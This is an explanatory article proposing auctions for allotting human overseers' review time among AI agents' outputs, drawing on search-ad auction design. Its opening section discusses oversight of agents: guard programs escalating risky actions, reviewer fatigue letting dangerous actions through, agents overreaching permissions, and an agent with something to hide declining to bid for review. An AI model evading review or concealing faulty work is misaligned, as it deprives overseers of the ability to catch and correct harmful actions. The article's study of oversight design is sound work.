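# Auctioning Human Review Time Among Competing AI Outputs

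## Why is human review of AI output scarce, and what would an auction sell?

An auction for review time is a proposed way to decide which pieces of AI work a person looks at. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, now produce more work, questions and warnings than the people responsible for them can read. Under the proposal, an agent, its owner, or a system that flags other agents' outputs would bid for the time of a human reviewer, called the overseer, roughly as advertisers bid for a place in search results. Each thing competing for that time is a review item, and the auction would sell review slots, such as ten minutes of reading or the next place in the overseer's queue.

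Economists usually recommend an auction when a good is scarce and only the would-be buyers know what it is worth to them. Human attention is scarce here, but it differs in an important way from most things that auctions sell.

### How large the shortage is

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. For research staff alone, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary that also describes the study's method. The study counted only sessions that employees had started themselves, including the helper agents those sessions launched, and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee. It excluded waits of more than thirty minutes, so the agents' total may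 still include some shorter idle time.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person to respond. But a waiting agent costs little, and Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

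Reading time is the better measure of the shortage. The study converted each week's agent output into words, at 0.75 words per token (the fragment of text that a model produces at each step), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours to read what their agents wrote in a week, legal and policy staff 26, finance and accounting 43, and engineering and research 424. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much agent output is intermediate work that later steps replace, but someone or something has to choose which part the engineer reads.

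This is one company's account of itself, and the company sells the agents in question. Park notes that the study gives only aggregate figures, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and that the company's headcount tripled within a year. Anthropic has also rebuilt its work around agents more thoroughly than most employers have, so it is not representative of other workplaces, though they may come to resemble it.

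Evidence from elsewhere is thinner but points in the same direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. So one system can need about a third more review than another that looks equally good. Presumably the one that needed less review was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong, and any scheme for allotting review has to improve that identification.

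### Why attention is not like machine time

Engineers already have designs for auctioning a scarce input to AI. *Inference Auctions* (2026), for example, describes a market in which users bid to have their requests run on shared machines. An hour of a person's attention varies more than an hour of processor time, because it depends on the time of day and how long the person has already worked.

Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies showed in 1948 that people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them as the session went on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but note that its cause remains unsettled. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two candidate explanations. Observers may lose the ability to tell a target from a non-target, or they may start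 to demand stronger evidence before they report one.

The nearest working example is in hospitals, where clinical software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings all day. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separated two ways this could wear people down. One is overload, from the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. An auction might ease overload by filtering out useless items, but it would not reduce desensitisation if the same bidder kept winning with the same kind of warning.

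People who supervise AI agents show similar lapses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 96 of 238 ordinary permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Outside the laboratory, some users stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Neither result isolates tiredness, since a fresh reader may also approve a prompt that shows an unreadable command. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to showing how attention changes over time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11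 when one trouble-free task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, how closely overseers read depends partly on what they read just before.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out how fatigue would affect a common safety arrangement. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, lets the low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest, holding them until a person decides. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31). A language model then labelled the same actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious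 one called 45 safe. The 0.52 suggests how contestable such labels are, but it does not measure how much people would disagree, because a model played all three roles.

Turan then assumes a reviewer who is perfect up to a capacity of C reviews and gets steadily worse after that. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th item. The chance of catching a problem falls to 60% by the 45th item and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied how many of the actions the guard escalated and recorded the share of dangerous ones that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

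| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises at first as the guard escalates more, because the guard alone lets dangerous actions run. Past a certain point it falls, because the tired reviewer approves actions that a fresh one would have stopped. This curve comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan chose the formula, and any formula in which reliability drops far enough will bend the curve the same way. The human evidence supports only the direction of the decline. The reviewer's capacity and the steepness of the decline are guesses, and a real reviewer might stay reliable for much longer or be unreliable from the first item.

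Even so, each review slot sold makes the later ones worth a little less, including to bidders who have already paid for them. Unlike the owner of an idle processor, the seller therefore has a reason to leave some time unsold even when buyers are waiting.

### What competes for review

Three kinds of review item end up in the same queue, and a bidder would want different things from each.

An agent may have a question. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, illustrate this with two coding agents that work for the same person and stop at the same moment. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Here the agent's interest and the overseer's largely coincide, since an answer lets the work go on. The cost is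 to the other agent, which waits longer. (Wang and colleagues solve the problem with a central controller that sees every task, and use no bids.)

An agent may instead have an output awaiting approval, such as a finished piece of code or a command it needs permission to run. The agent's owner benefits from quick approval. A careful reviewer who finds a fault delays the work, so the bidder may place the least value on the reviews that are most useful to the overseer.

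Reviewers may also have to check warnings about another system's output. When a monitoring program flags a transaction or an odd change to a file, the agent responsible has nothing to gain from a reviewer's attention, so any bid has to come from the monitor or whoever runs it.

An auction could allot the time overseers spend watching agents run and checking their results, but not the time they spend preparing. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found that oversight often starts before an agent has produced anything. Developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it run and checking the results. The preparation happens before there is any item to bid for, so an overseer whose whole day is auctioned will have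 no time for it.

Review of deployed agents also differs from the human labelling that companies use in training. A labeller compares or rates a model's answers to improve the next version, and no task is on hold in the meantime. The company training the model chooses which answers to have labelled, based on what will improve the model most, and has little need of an auction because it is the only buyer. In deployment, the reviewer decides whether a particular action goes ahead, and many parties want the same reviewer at once. The two kinds of work can overlap, because developers can reuse people's interactions with deployed agents as training data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point this out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight shapes later models. A careless approval in a crowded queue may then let a harmful action through and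 also make later models worse.

### How a one-slot auction works

Most agents now compete for human attention by asking for it, and asking is free. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children: one who needs a juice box opened calls it an emergency, in the same tone as one who is bleeding from a cut finger. Charging for review time would give agents with minor requests a reason to wait.

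Suppose an overseer has ten minutes left today, enough to review one item. Three bidders want the slot, and they pay in tokens, which here means a currency issued to them by their owners, not fragments of text. The slot's value to a bidder is what a useful review would be worth to it, which is 9 tokens for the checkout agent, 6 for the sales-report agent, and 4 for a monitor with a warning about a third agent. A bid is the amount a bidder says it would pay, which may differ from the slot's value to it.

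If the winner had to pay its own bid, the checkout agent would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 9, because the slot is worth 9 to it. It would do better to guess what the others will bid and go slightly higher. Every bidder would be guessing, so the overseer could no longer tell from the bids which one needed the time most.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their values, the checkout agent wins and pays 6 for a slot worth 9 to it, a gain of 3. If it bid 7 instead, it would still win and pay 6, but if it bid 5, it would lose the slot and the gain. Bidding above its value can also hurt an agent. If the sales-report agent bids 10, it wins but pays 9 for a slot worth 6 to it, a loss of 3.

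In general, let v be a bidder's value and m the highest bid among the others. The bidder gains v − m by winning and nothing by losing, so it does better to win when v is larger than m and to lose when v is smaller. Bidding exactly v produces that result for any m, so the bidder doesn't need to guess what others will bid. Economists call auction rules incentive compatible when a bidder does best by reporting its true value.

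The result depends on conditions that an office full of agents may not meet. The bidder must value the review accurately, count the tokens it spends as a loss, and treat the sale as a single event. *Inference Auctions* discusses the last condition for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to many items. Honest bidding is best within one round, but a bidder with a fixed budget for many rounds can run out of money too early. Suppose the checkout agent has 10 tokens for the day. It bids honestly in the morning and pays 6 for a review worth 9, which leaves it with 4 when a review worth 20 comes up at a price of 8. It gains 3 tokens' worth of value, but would have gained 12 if it had skipped the morning auction.

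Honest bids show what a review is worth to the bidders, which may differ from what it is worth to the overseer, and no payment rule fixes this by itself. The monitor bid 4 and lost, but its warning may have been about a mistake that would harm the overseer far more than a confused discount at the checkout.

### The proposal and its open questions

The full proposal has three parts, and the second and third are attempts to close that gap.

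Agents and monitors first bid for review slots, using information about their own work that the overseer could get only by reading it. This raises the questions of why software would report that information honestly and what value a token has to it. An agent with something to hide might also not bid.

The auctioneer then multiplies each bid by a quality score, which estimates how likely the item is to be worth reviewing. Advertising auctions use similar weights to decide which advertisements appear. If the checkout agent could have answered most of its past questions itself, its score might be 0.3, against 0.5 for the sales-report agent and 0.9 for a monitor that is usually right. The weighted bids are 2.7, 3.0 and 3.6, so the monitor gets the ten minutes. The outcome now depends on how well the scores are estimated, and past reviews provide little evidence about a new agent or a new kind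 of failure.

Finally, what the bidder pays depends on verified usefulness, meaning that a stated test later shows the review was worth the time. A monitor whose warning proved sound might get its tokens back, while one that raised a false alarm would lose them. This penalizes exaggeration even by a bidder with plenty of tokens, but someone has to judge which reviews were useful. If reviewers agree on what is risky only as well as Turan's three personas did, they may also disagree on usefulness. A simple test would also count a careful review that finds nothing wrong as a waste, even though such a review can be worthwhile.

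No published study appears to have tried all three parts together on human review of AI output. Of the closest studies, *Inference Auctions* allots machine time, and *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulates users who bid to have their posts seen by other users. In the simulation, these bidders ended up 36.3% better off on average than under the baseline methods. The design also taxes posts that serve their readers badly.

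## How do ad auctions decide who is seen and who pays what?

Search engines have auctioned ranked places on a page since 1997, and the proposal for auctioning review time takes its bidding and quality scores from them. An overseer's queue is also a ranked list, so the rules for selling several places at once matter as much as the rule for selling a single ten-minute slot. Search engines repeatedly fixed problems with those rules, mostly in response to how advertisers behaved under the previous version.

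### From flat fees to paying your own bid

From 1994, websites mostly charged advertisers a flat fee per thousand showings of an ad. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how advertisers and websites negotiated each contract separately, typically for at least a few thousand dollars a month. New advertisers were slow to enter, and everyone who visited a site saw the same banner.

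In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began to auction ad places next to search results. An advertiser chose a keyword, a search term that would bring up its ad, and bid the amount it would pay per click. The search engine listed the ads from the highest bid to the lowest and charged each advertiser its own bid for each click. Small advertisers could now take part and show their ads only to people searching for what they sold. But advertisers also had a reason to keep changing their bids.

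Edelman and colleagues explain why with an example of two ad slots and three advertisers. The first slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to the third.

The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to be sure of a place. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 to come first. The $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, the $10 advertiser with $2.04, and so on up to about $3. At $3.01, the $4 advertiser would make 99 cents on each of 200 clicks, or $198. If it returns to $2.01 and takes second place, it makes $1.99 on each of 100 clicks, or $199. So it drops back, the $10 advertiser follows it down to $2.02, and the bids start rising again. No set of bids would leave all three advertisers content to stop.

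This rewards the advertiser who can change bids fastest. Suppose the $10 advertiser has a program that adjusts its bid at once, while the other two advertisers change theirs by hand once a day. The $4 advertiser then gains nothing by bidding more than $2.01, because the program will immediately outbid it. The search engine collects about $2 a click, and would collect no more even if clicks were worth a hundred times as much to the top two advertisers. If the bidders were AI agents, they would all have such a program.

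*Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, which uses bidding data from Yahoo, concludes that these details matter even when many advertisers compete, and that auction design is "a first-order question" in these markets.

### Paying the next bid

In February 2002, Google introduced its fix, the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each winner pays just enough to stay above the next bidder. An advertiser in first place never wants to pay more than a cent above the bid below it, so Google made that the price. Overture later adopted GSP too.

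In the example, honest bids are $10, $4 and $2. Ignoring the extra cents, the $10 advertiser pays $4 for each of 200 clicks, or $800, and the $4 advertiser pays $2 for each of 100 clicks, or $200. Neither can do better by changing its bid. The $10 advertiser now keeps $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200. If it dropped to second place, it would keep $8 on each of 100 clicks, or $800.

Economists already had another way to sell several things at once, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the total loss its presence causes the other bidders. Without the $4 advertiser, the $2 advertiser would have had second place, with 100 clicks worth $200 to it, so the $4 advertiser pays $200, as it does under GSP. The $10 advertiser pushes the $4 advertiser down from 200 clicks to 100, a loss of $400, and pushes the $2 advertiser off the page, a loss of $200. It therefore pays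 $600, compared with $800 under GSP.

For any number of places, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the clicks in each place and b₁, b₂ and so on are the bids from the top down, the total VCG payment for place i is

payment for place i = (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) × bᵢ₊₁ + payment for place i + 1.

When there is only one place to sell, GSP and VCG are both the ordinary second-price auction, in which honest bidding is best. If there are more places, honest bidding remains best only under VCG. Edelman and colleagues show this by raising the clicks in second place from 100 to 199. The table gives the $10 advertiser's position when the other two bid honestly.

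| Clicks in second place | Rule | Its payment in first place | What it keeps in first place | What it would keep in second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | GSP | $800 | $1,200 | $800 |
| 100 | VCG | $600 | $1,400 | $800 |
| 199 | GSP | $800 | $1,200 | $1,592 |
| 199 | VCG | $402 | $1,598 | $1,592 |

With 199 clicks in second place, the $10 advertiser does better under GSP by bidding $3, because it loses only one click and halves the price of the rest. Under VCG, an honest bid wins it first place for $402, which is $4 for the one click it takes from the $4 advertiser plus $2 for each of the 199 it takes from the $2 advertiser. First place brings one more click than second, worth $10, for an extra $4, so the honest bid is still best.

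Ads can still end up in the right order when advertisers bid dishonestly. Edelman and colleagues looked for sets of bids at which no advertiser would want to trade places and payments with the one above it. In one such set, every advertiser gets the same place and pays the same amount as under honest VCG bidding. In any other, the search engine collects at least as much. With 199 clicks in second place, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 in the set that matches VCG, and the $10 advertiser pays that amount for each of its 200 clicks, or $402 in total.

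But the bids become harder to interpret. If the second slot gets 100 clicks, the same calculation gives the $4 advertiser a bid of $3. Its bid depends on the page layout, even though its value per click hasn't changed. This matters little to a search engine as long as the ads are in the right order, but it would be more of a problem for an overseer who wanted to learn from the bids how much each review was worth.

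The theory also assumes that bidders have learned one another's values, which people may not manage. McLaughlin and Friedman (2016), in *Online ad auctions*, tested both rules in a laboratory, where groups of four people bid for three places and could change their bids at any time during three-minute rounds. Each person knew only their own value per click. The experiment measured efficiency, the share of the available value that the bidders obtained as a group. VCG did about 3% better when values were far apart, and 10–20% better in more competitive settings, where values were close together. Revenue was similar under both rules. Efficiency fell well short of 100% under both, so people did not bid perfectly even under VCG. An earlier experiment by other researchers found no significant difference between the two rules, but it used only one set of values and had noisier data. Google funded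 McLaughlin and Friedman's work.

### How quality scores change the order and the price

When advertisers pay only for clicks, ranking ads by bid alone can waste the best place on the page. An ad with a $10 bid earns the search engine nothing if nobody clicks it.

Google's answer was to multiply each bid by a quality score. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the basic version, in which the score is the predicted clickthrough rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. Bid times score is then the revenue the search engine can expect from one showing. Each advertiser pays the lowest amount per click that would keep its place:

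price per click = next advertiser's bid × next advertiser's score ÷ own score.

Suppose three ads compete for two places, and the score is the number of clicks predicted per 100 showings.

| Ad | Bid per click | Score | Bid × score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 5 | 20 | First | 12 ÷ 5 = $2.40 |
| B | $6 | 2 | 12 | Second | 9 ÷ 2 = $4.50 |
| C | $3 | 3 | 9 | None | – |

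Ad B has the highest bid but ranks second, and its advertiser pays almost twice as much per click as the advertiser ranked above it. If ad A's score rose to 6, its price would fall to $2.00 even if no bids changed. Advertisers therefore have a financial reason to raise their scores.

The monitor won the overseer's ten minutes. Under the same formula, it would pay the next weighted bid, 3.0, divided by its own score, 0.9, or about 3.3 tokens.

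With quality scores, an advertiser in a GSP auction can still gain by bidding below its value when the second place is nearly as good as the first. This is because, as Edelman and colleagues show, a GSP auction with scores works like one without them in which each advertiser's bid and value are multiplied by its score.

Google at first scored ads only on predicted clicks. By 2006 it had moved to a less transparent score that also considered the relevance of the ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's web page. Varian's reason for looking beyond clicks is that people who have a good experience after clicking an ad will probably click more ads in future, and people who have a bad one will click fewer.

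Google's *About Ad Rank* now lists six factors that determine an ad's rank. Apart from the bid, they are:

- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, including how useful and relevant they are, how easy the page is to navigate, and what the ad leads people to expect of it
- minimum thresholds that an ad has to reach before it can appear
- how close the competition is
- the context of the search, such as its wording, the person's location and device, and the time
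- the expected effect of additions such as a phone number or extra links

Google recalculates each ad's rank for every search, and an ad must meet a threshold rank to appear. The thresholds work like a reserve price, the lowest weighted bid at which any bidder gets a place. In Google's example, seven ads have ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs a rank of at least 0 to appear anywhere and at least 40 to appear above the search results. The first two ads therefore appear at the top, the next two appear lower down, and the last three don't appear.

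In another departure from the textbook rule, Google currently gives two ads with similar ranks a similar chance of winning the place. As the gap widens, the higher-ranked ad becomes more likely to win, but may also pay more per click for the greater certainty. A Google vice president may have been referring to something similar in an email read out in the US antitrust case over Google's search business. According to AdExchanger's *The DOJ Wins Its Search Antitrust Case Against Google*, the vice president joked about having to tell advertisers that "we randomly disable you if you don't bid high enough".

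### Readers who learn from the ranking

In all these calculations, a position brings a fixed number of clicks whatever ads are around it. Real readers decide whether an ad is worth their time, and stop when they expect the rest to be useless. The economists Susan Athey and Glenn Ellison model an auction with such readers. Each click takes some effort, and readers use an ad's position to judge how likely it is to help.

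In an example with invented numbers, meeting a reader's need is worth $1 to the reader, and each click takes effort worth 20 cents. Three ads have a 50%, a 30% and a 10% chance of meeting the need, but the reader can't tell from the ads which is which. If every advertiser earns $10 from each reader it satisfies, a click is worth $5, $3 and $1 to them respectively, so their bids put the ads in order of usefulness.

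A reader who understands this tries the first ad, tries the second if the first fails, and then stops, because a 10% chance of gaining $1 isn't worth 20 cents. This leaves the reader 35 cents better off on average. If the ads were in random order, the reader's best plan would be to keep clicking until an ad worked or none were left, for an average gain of 25 cents. The ranking is therefore worth 10 cents to the reader, even though no advertiser was trying to inform readers.

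Chen and He reach a similar result in their own model. More relevant sellers bid more for a keyword, so the order of the ads reveals which sellers are relevant, and consumers search efficiently as a result.

A reserve price can also make readers better off when searching takes effort, as *Optimally Integrating Ad Auction into E-Commerce Platforms* (2020) notes. In practice readers don't know the exact chances, and some would waste a click on the third ad. A reserve price of $2 a click would keep it off the page. Every remaining ad would have at least a 20% chance of helping, which is enough to justify a click. A reserve above $3 would also remove the second ad, which readers wanted to see.

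All this depends on the advertisers earning about the same from a satisfied reader. *The Strategy of Firms in Contextual Advertising Auctions* models firms that sell at the same market price but may have different costs. In the special case where their costs are equal, the firms sort by relevance, as they do in Athey and Ellison's model. If the advertiser whose ad has a 10% chance of satisfying a reader earned $60 from each satisfied reader, a click would be worth $6 to that advertiser and its ad would come first. Readers who trusted the order would then start with the ad least likely to satisfy them. An auction for review time would need a similar match between what a review is worth to the bidder and how useful it is to the overseer, and an agent waiting for approval of faulty work would break that match.

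In the same work, consumers who highly value what they are looking for tend to give up earlier, so firms lower on the list get less valuable customers. A click may therefore be worth less in a lower place, but GSP lets an advertiser state only one value for clicks in all places.

An auction can also drop the fixed ranking rule. *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users* (2008) assumes that seeing an ad affects what the user does next, including whether they read on. The auctioneer accounts for this when ordering the ads, so an ad that drives readers away may rank lower than its bid and clickthrough rate would suggest. With VCG prices, honest bidding is still the best strategy for advertisers.

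### Charging for harm to future attention

A bad ad can also make people less willing to look at the next one, or at the whole site. The advertiser has no reason to care, because the loss falls mainly on the platform and other advertisers. In 2007 Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed charging advertisers for this loss.

Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, explain how the charge works when there is one place to sell. The platform first estimates how much future revenue it would lose by showing each ad. It subtracts that amount from the ad's bid and removes any ad whose adjusted bid is below zero. The highest adjusted bid wins, and the winner pays

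price = (runner-up's bid − runner-up's harm) + winner's own harm.

Honest bidding is still best here, as in the ordinary second-price auction.

Stourm and Bax illustrate the effect with ten advertisers whose values and harms they drew at random from a model. In this example, adding the charge to an ordinary second-price auction changes who wins.

| | Ordinary second-price auction | With the charge for harm |
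|---|---|---|
| Winner's value for the place | 6.04 | 4.50 |
| Harm done by the winner's ad | 2.20 | −0.09 (a small benefit) |
| Winner's payment | 5.57 | 3.75 |
| Platform's revenue after the later loss or gain | 3.37 | 3.84 |
| Winner's profit | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Viewers see a better ad, the platform earns more in the long run, and the winning advertiser makes a larger profit than the winner of the ordinary auction did. The advertiser that loses its place is worse off. Stourm and Bax show that advertisers as a group gain if enough of them compete, and that more competitors are needed when the most annoying ads are also the most effective. With too few competitors, the charge can raise the platform's revenue and lower advertisers' profits. The calculation also assumes that the platform and the advertiser both know how much harm an ad does, but in practice the platform has to estimate it from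 experiments and feedback.

With quality scores alone, an advertiser with a poor ad and no competitors pays only the reserve price in a GSP auction, but Abrams and Schwarz's charge makes the winner always pay at least the estimated cost of the harm its ad does.

In search advertising most of that harm comes after a click, but elsewhere just seeing an ad can be unpleasant. Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, works out how to charge for seeing an ad when the advertiser pays only for clicks. Suppose that each showing does 1 cent of harm, that 5% of showings lead to a click, and that the advertiser bids $4 per click. The bid is worth 20 cents per showing, so the platform enters it in the auction as 19 cents. If the ad wins and somebody clicks, the advertiser pays the auction price plus 20 cents, which covers the harm of the average twenty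 showings per click. In general, the platform can collect the charge at any event, as long as the expected total stays the same. An auction for review time could use the same arithmetic to charge for the overseer's reading when payments fall due only some of the time.

### What happened when Google tried VCG

Search engines didn't simply use VCG, even though it makes honest bidding the best strategy. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014), by Varian and Harris of Google, describes the two times the company considered it.

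A few months after GSP went live in 2002, its main architect, the engineer Eric Veach, devised an auction in which bidders would do best to bid honestly. Varian recognized it as VCG. Google seriously considered switching that summer but shelved the idea. GSP was growing fast and took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their usual bids. Edelman and colleagues point out that VCG never brings in more than GSP for the same bids, so the search engine would risk losing revenue until advertisers adjusted.

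In 2012, Google reconsidered the pricing rule for its contextual ads, which appear on other companies' web pages and match the text there. By then it had to decide more than the order of the ads. If it had one highly relevant ad and three mediocre ones, for example, it could get more clicks by enlarging the good ad and showing it alone. GSP has no obvious price for an ad that takes up four places. VCG does, because the winning advertiser pays the value that the other advertisers lose when its ad is shown.

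Honest bidding had practical advantages too. Contextual ads sometimes also competed in ordinary second-price auctions, where bids that advertisers had lowered to suit GSP were at a disadvantage. Clickthrough rates hardly vary with position in a horizontal row of ads but can vary a lot in a vertical list, so the best GSP bid depends on the layout, which the advertiser doesn't know. Under VCG, the advertiser only has to state what a click is worth.

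Varian and Harris show that a search engine can charge VCG prices click by click, without knowing in advance how many clicks each place will bring. In the example with 200 and 100 clicks, the search engine charges the $10 advertiser $4 for each click on its own ad. It credits that advertiser $2, the difference between the next two bids, for each click on the second ad. The advertiser therefore pays $800 − $200 = $600, the correct VCG payment.

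The new system started in late 2012. Varian and Harris report that the many special cases made it harder to build than the elegant theory suggests, and that the result was reasonably close to a pure VCG auction but not identical to one. It made changes such as resizing ads much simpler. They thought it was working well, but they give no figures and were writing about their own employer's product. They also point out that VCG gives advertisers an incentive to be honest, but not necessarily the publishers who sell the space.

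### What the large platforms use now

Ausubel (2025) reports in *Auction Design for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Sponsored Search* that search advertising still runs largely on versions of GSP. Facebook chose VCG in 2010, according to McLaughlin and Friedman. Its owner, Meta, now combines the bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality into a total value score, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Meta does not appear to have published how it currently sets the price.

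On November 17, 2021, Google finished moving AdSense for Content, its service for placing contextual ads on other companies' websites, to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. The change seems to have ended the VCG system that Varian and Harris described. It did not apply to AdSense for Search. Google said that many other sellers of display advertising had already switched, and that using the same rule would make buying simpler. Google evidently valued matching other sellers more than the advantages of honest bidding.

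Advertisers also do less of their own bidding. Over 80% of Google's advertisers, accounting for 60% of spending, used automated bidding in 2023, according to *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024). The advertiser sets a budget and a broad goal, and the platform that runs the auction also chooses the bids. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* also describes an option to pay only for conversions, meaning clicks that lead to a purchase or another result the advertiser wants.

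Ausubel points out that an AI assistant's answer in ordinary prose may have no first or second place to sell, and explores letting advertisers bid to influence the wording. OpenAI sells separate sponsored placements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction. Advertisers pay by the click, and the system can steer their ads towards clicks likely to lead to a conversion (AdNews, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads*, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would replace two manual limits on bids with targets for average cost (Southern, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*, 2026). An advertiser who sets such a target tells the platform what it would like to pay on average, and no longer states the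 most that a click is worth to it.

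## What would an auction for review time look like?

An auction for review time has to determine which items fit into the time available, as well as who values that time most. Ads in a list take up about the same space, but one review may take five minutes and another forty-five. One possible design combines the weighted bids of search advertising, the VCG payment rule, and a currency like the one American food banks use. The parts are known but the combination is untested, so a worked example can show how the rules operate but not how well they would work in an office.

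### The steps from bid to payment

Agents, their owners and monitors may all bid. Each bidder spends from its owner's account, because an owner could otherwise get more review time by starting more agents. Before the bidding opens, the overseer reserves some time for planning work with agents and for auditing items chosen at random, regardless of what anyone bid. An overseer with 90 minutes might reserve 30 and sell 60.

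A bid identifies the review item and gives three numbers: what a useful review would be worth to the bidder, how many minutes it would take, and how likely the bidder thinks it is to be useful. The auctioneer uses the last number as one input to its own estimate of that likelihood, called the quality score. It multiplies the stated value by the quality score to get the weighted bid, drops any item below the reserve price, and looks for the set of items that fits into the time for sale and has the highest total weighted bid.

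Each winner owes its VCG payment. After the review, the overseer records whether it was useful, using a test announced in advance, such as whether it led to any change. The auctioneer then collects what is due, updates the bidder's record and puts the spent tokens back into circulation.

### Sixty minutes and four items

Suppose the overseer has 60 minutes to sell, the reserve price is zero, and four items are waiting.

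| Item | Value if useful | Score | Minutes | Weighted bid | Weighted bid per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a warning about an unusual payment | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| B: a question about discounts at the checkout | 40 | 0.9 | 12 | 36 | 3.0 |
| C: a warning of a security hole in a large code change | 300 | 0.3 | 45 | 90 | 2.0 |
| D: a question about time zones | 25 | 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |

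The obvious method is to rank the items by expected value per minute and go down the list. D and B come first and use 17 minutes. A and C tie for third, but C needs 45 minutes and only 43 remain, so A gets the next slot. The three chosen items are worth 76 in total, and 33 minutes go unsold.

A, C and D together take exactly 60 minutes and are worth 130. The next-best choice, B and C, is worth 126. B loses because fitting in its 12 minutes would mean dropping at least one item from the better combination, even though B is the item most likely to benefit from review and has the second-highest value per minute.

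The auctioneer calculates each winner's payment by taking how well the other bidders could have done without that winner and subtracting how well they do when it wins. Dividing this payment by the winner's score gives a price that the winner pays only if the review proves useful.

| Winner | Others' best total without it | Others' total when it wins | VCG payment | Price if useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
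| A | 126 (B and C) | 110 (C and D) | 16 | 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 |
| C | 76 (A, B and D) | 40 (A and D) | 36 | 36 ÷ 0.3 = 120 |
| D | 126 (B and C) | 110 (A and C) | 16 | 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 |

If the scores are right, the two ways of charging bring in the same amount on average. The price a bidder pays on success is also the lowest value it could have stated and still won. For example, A would have tied with a bid of 80, since 80 × 0.2 = 16 and 16 + 110 = 126.

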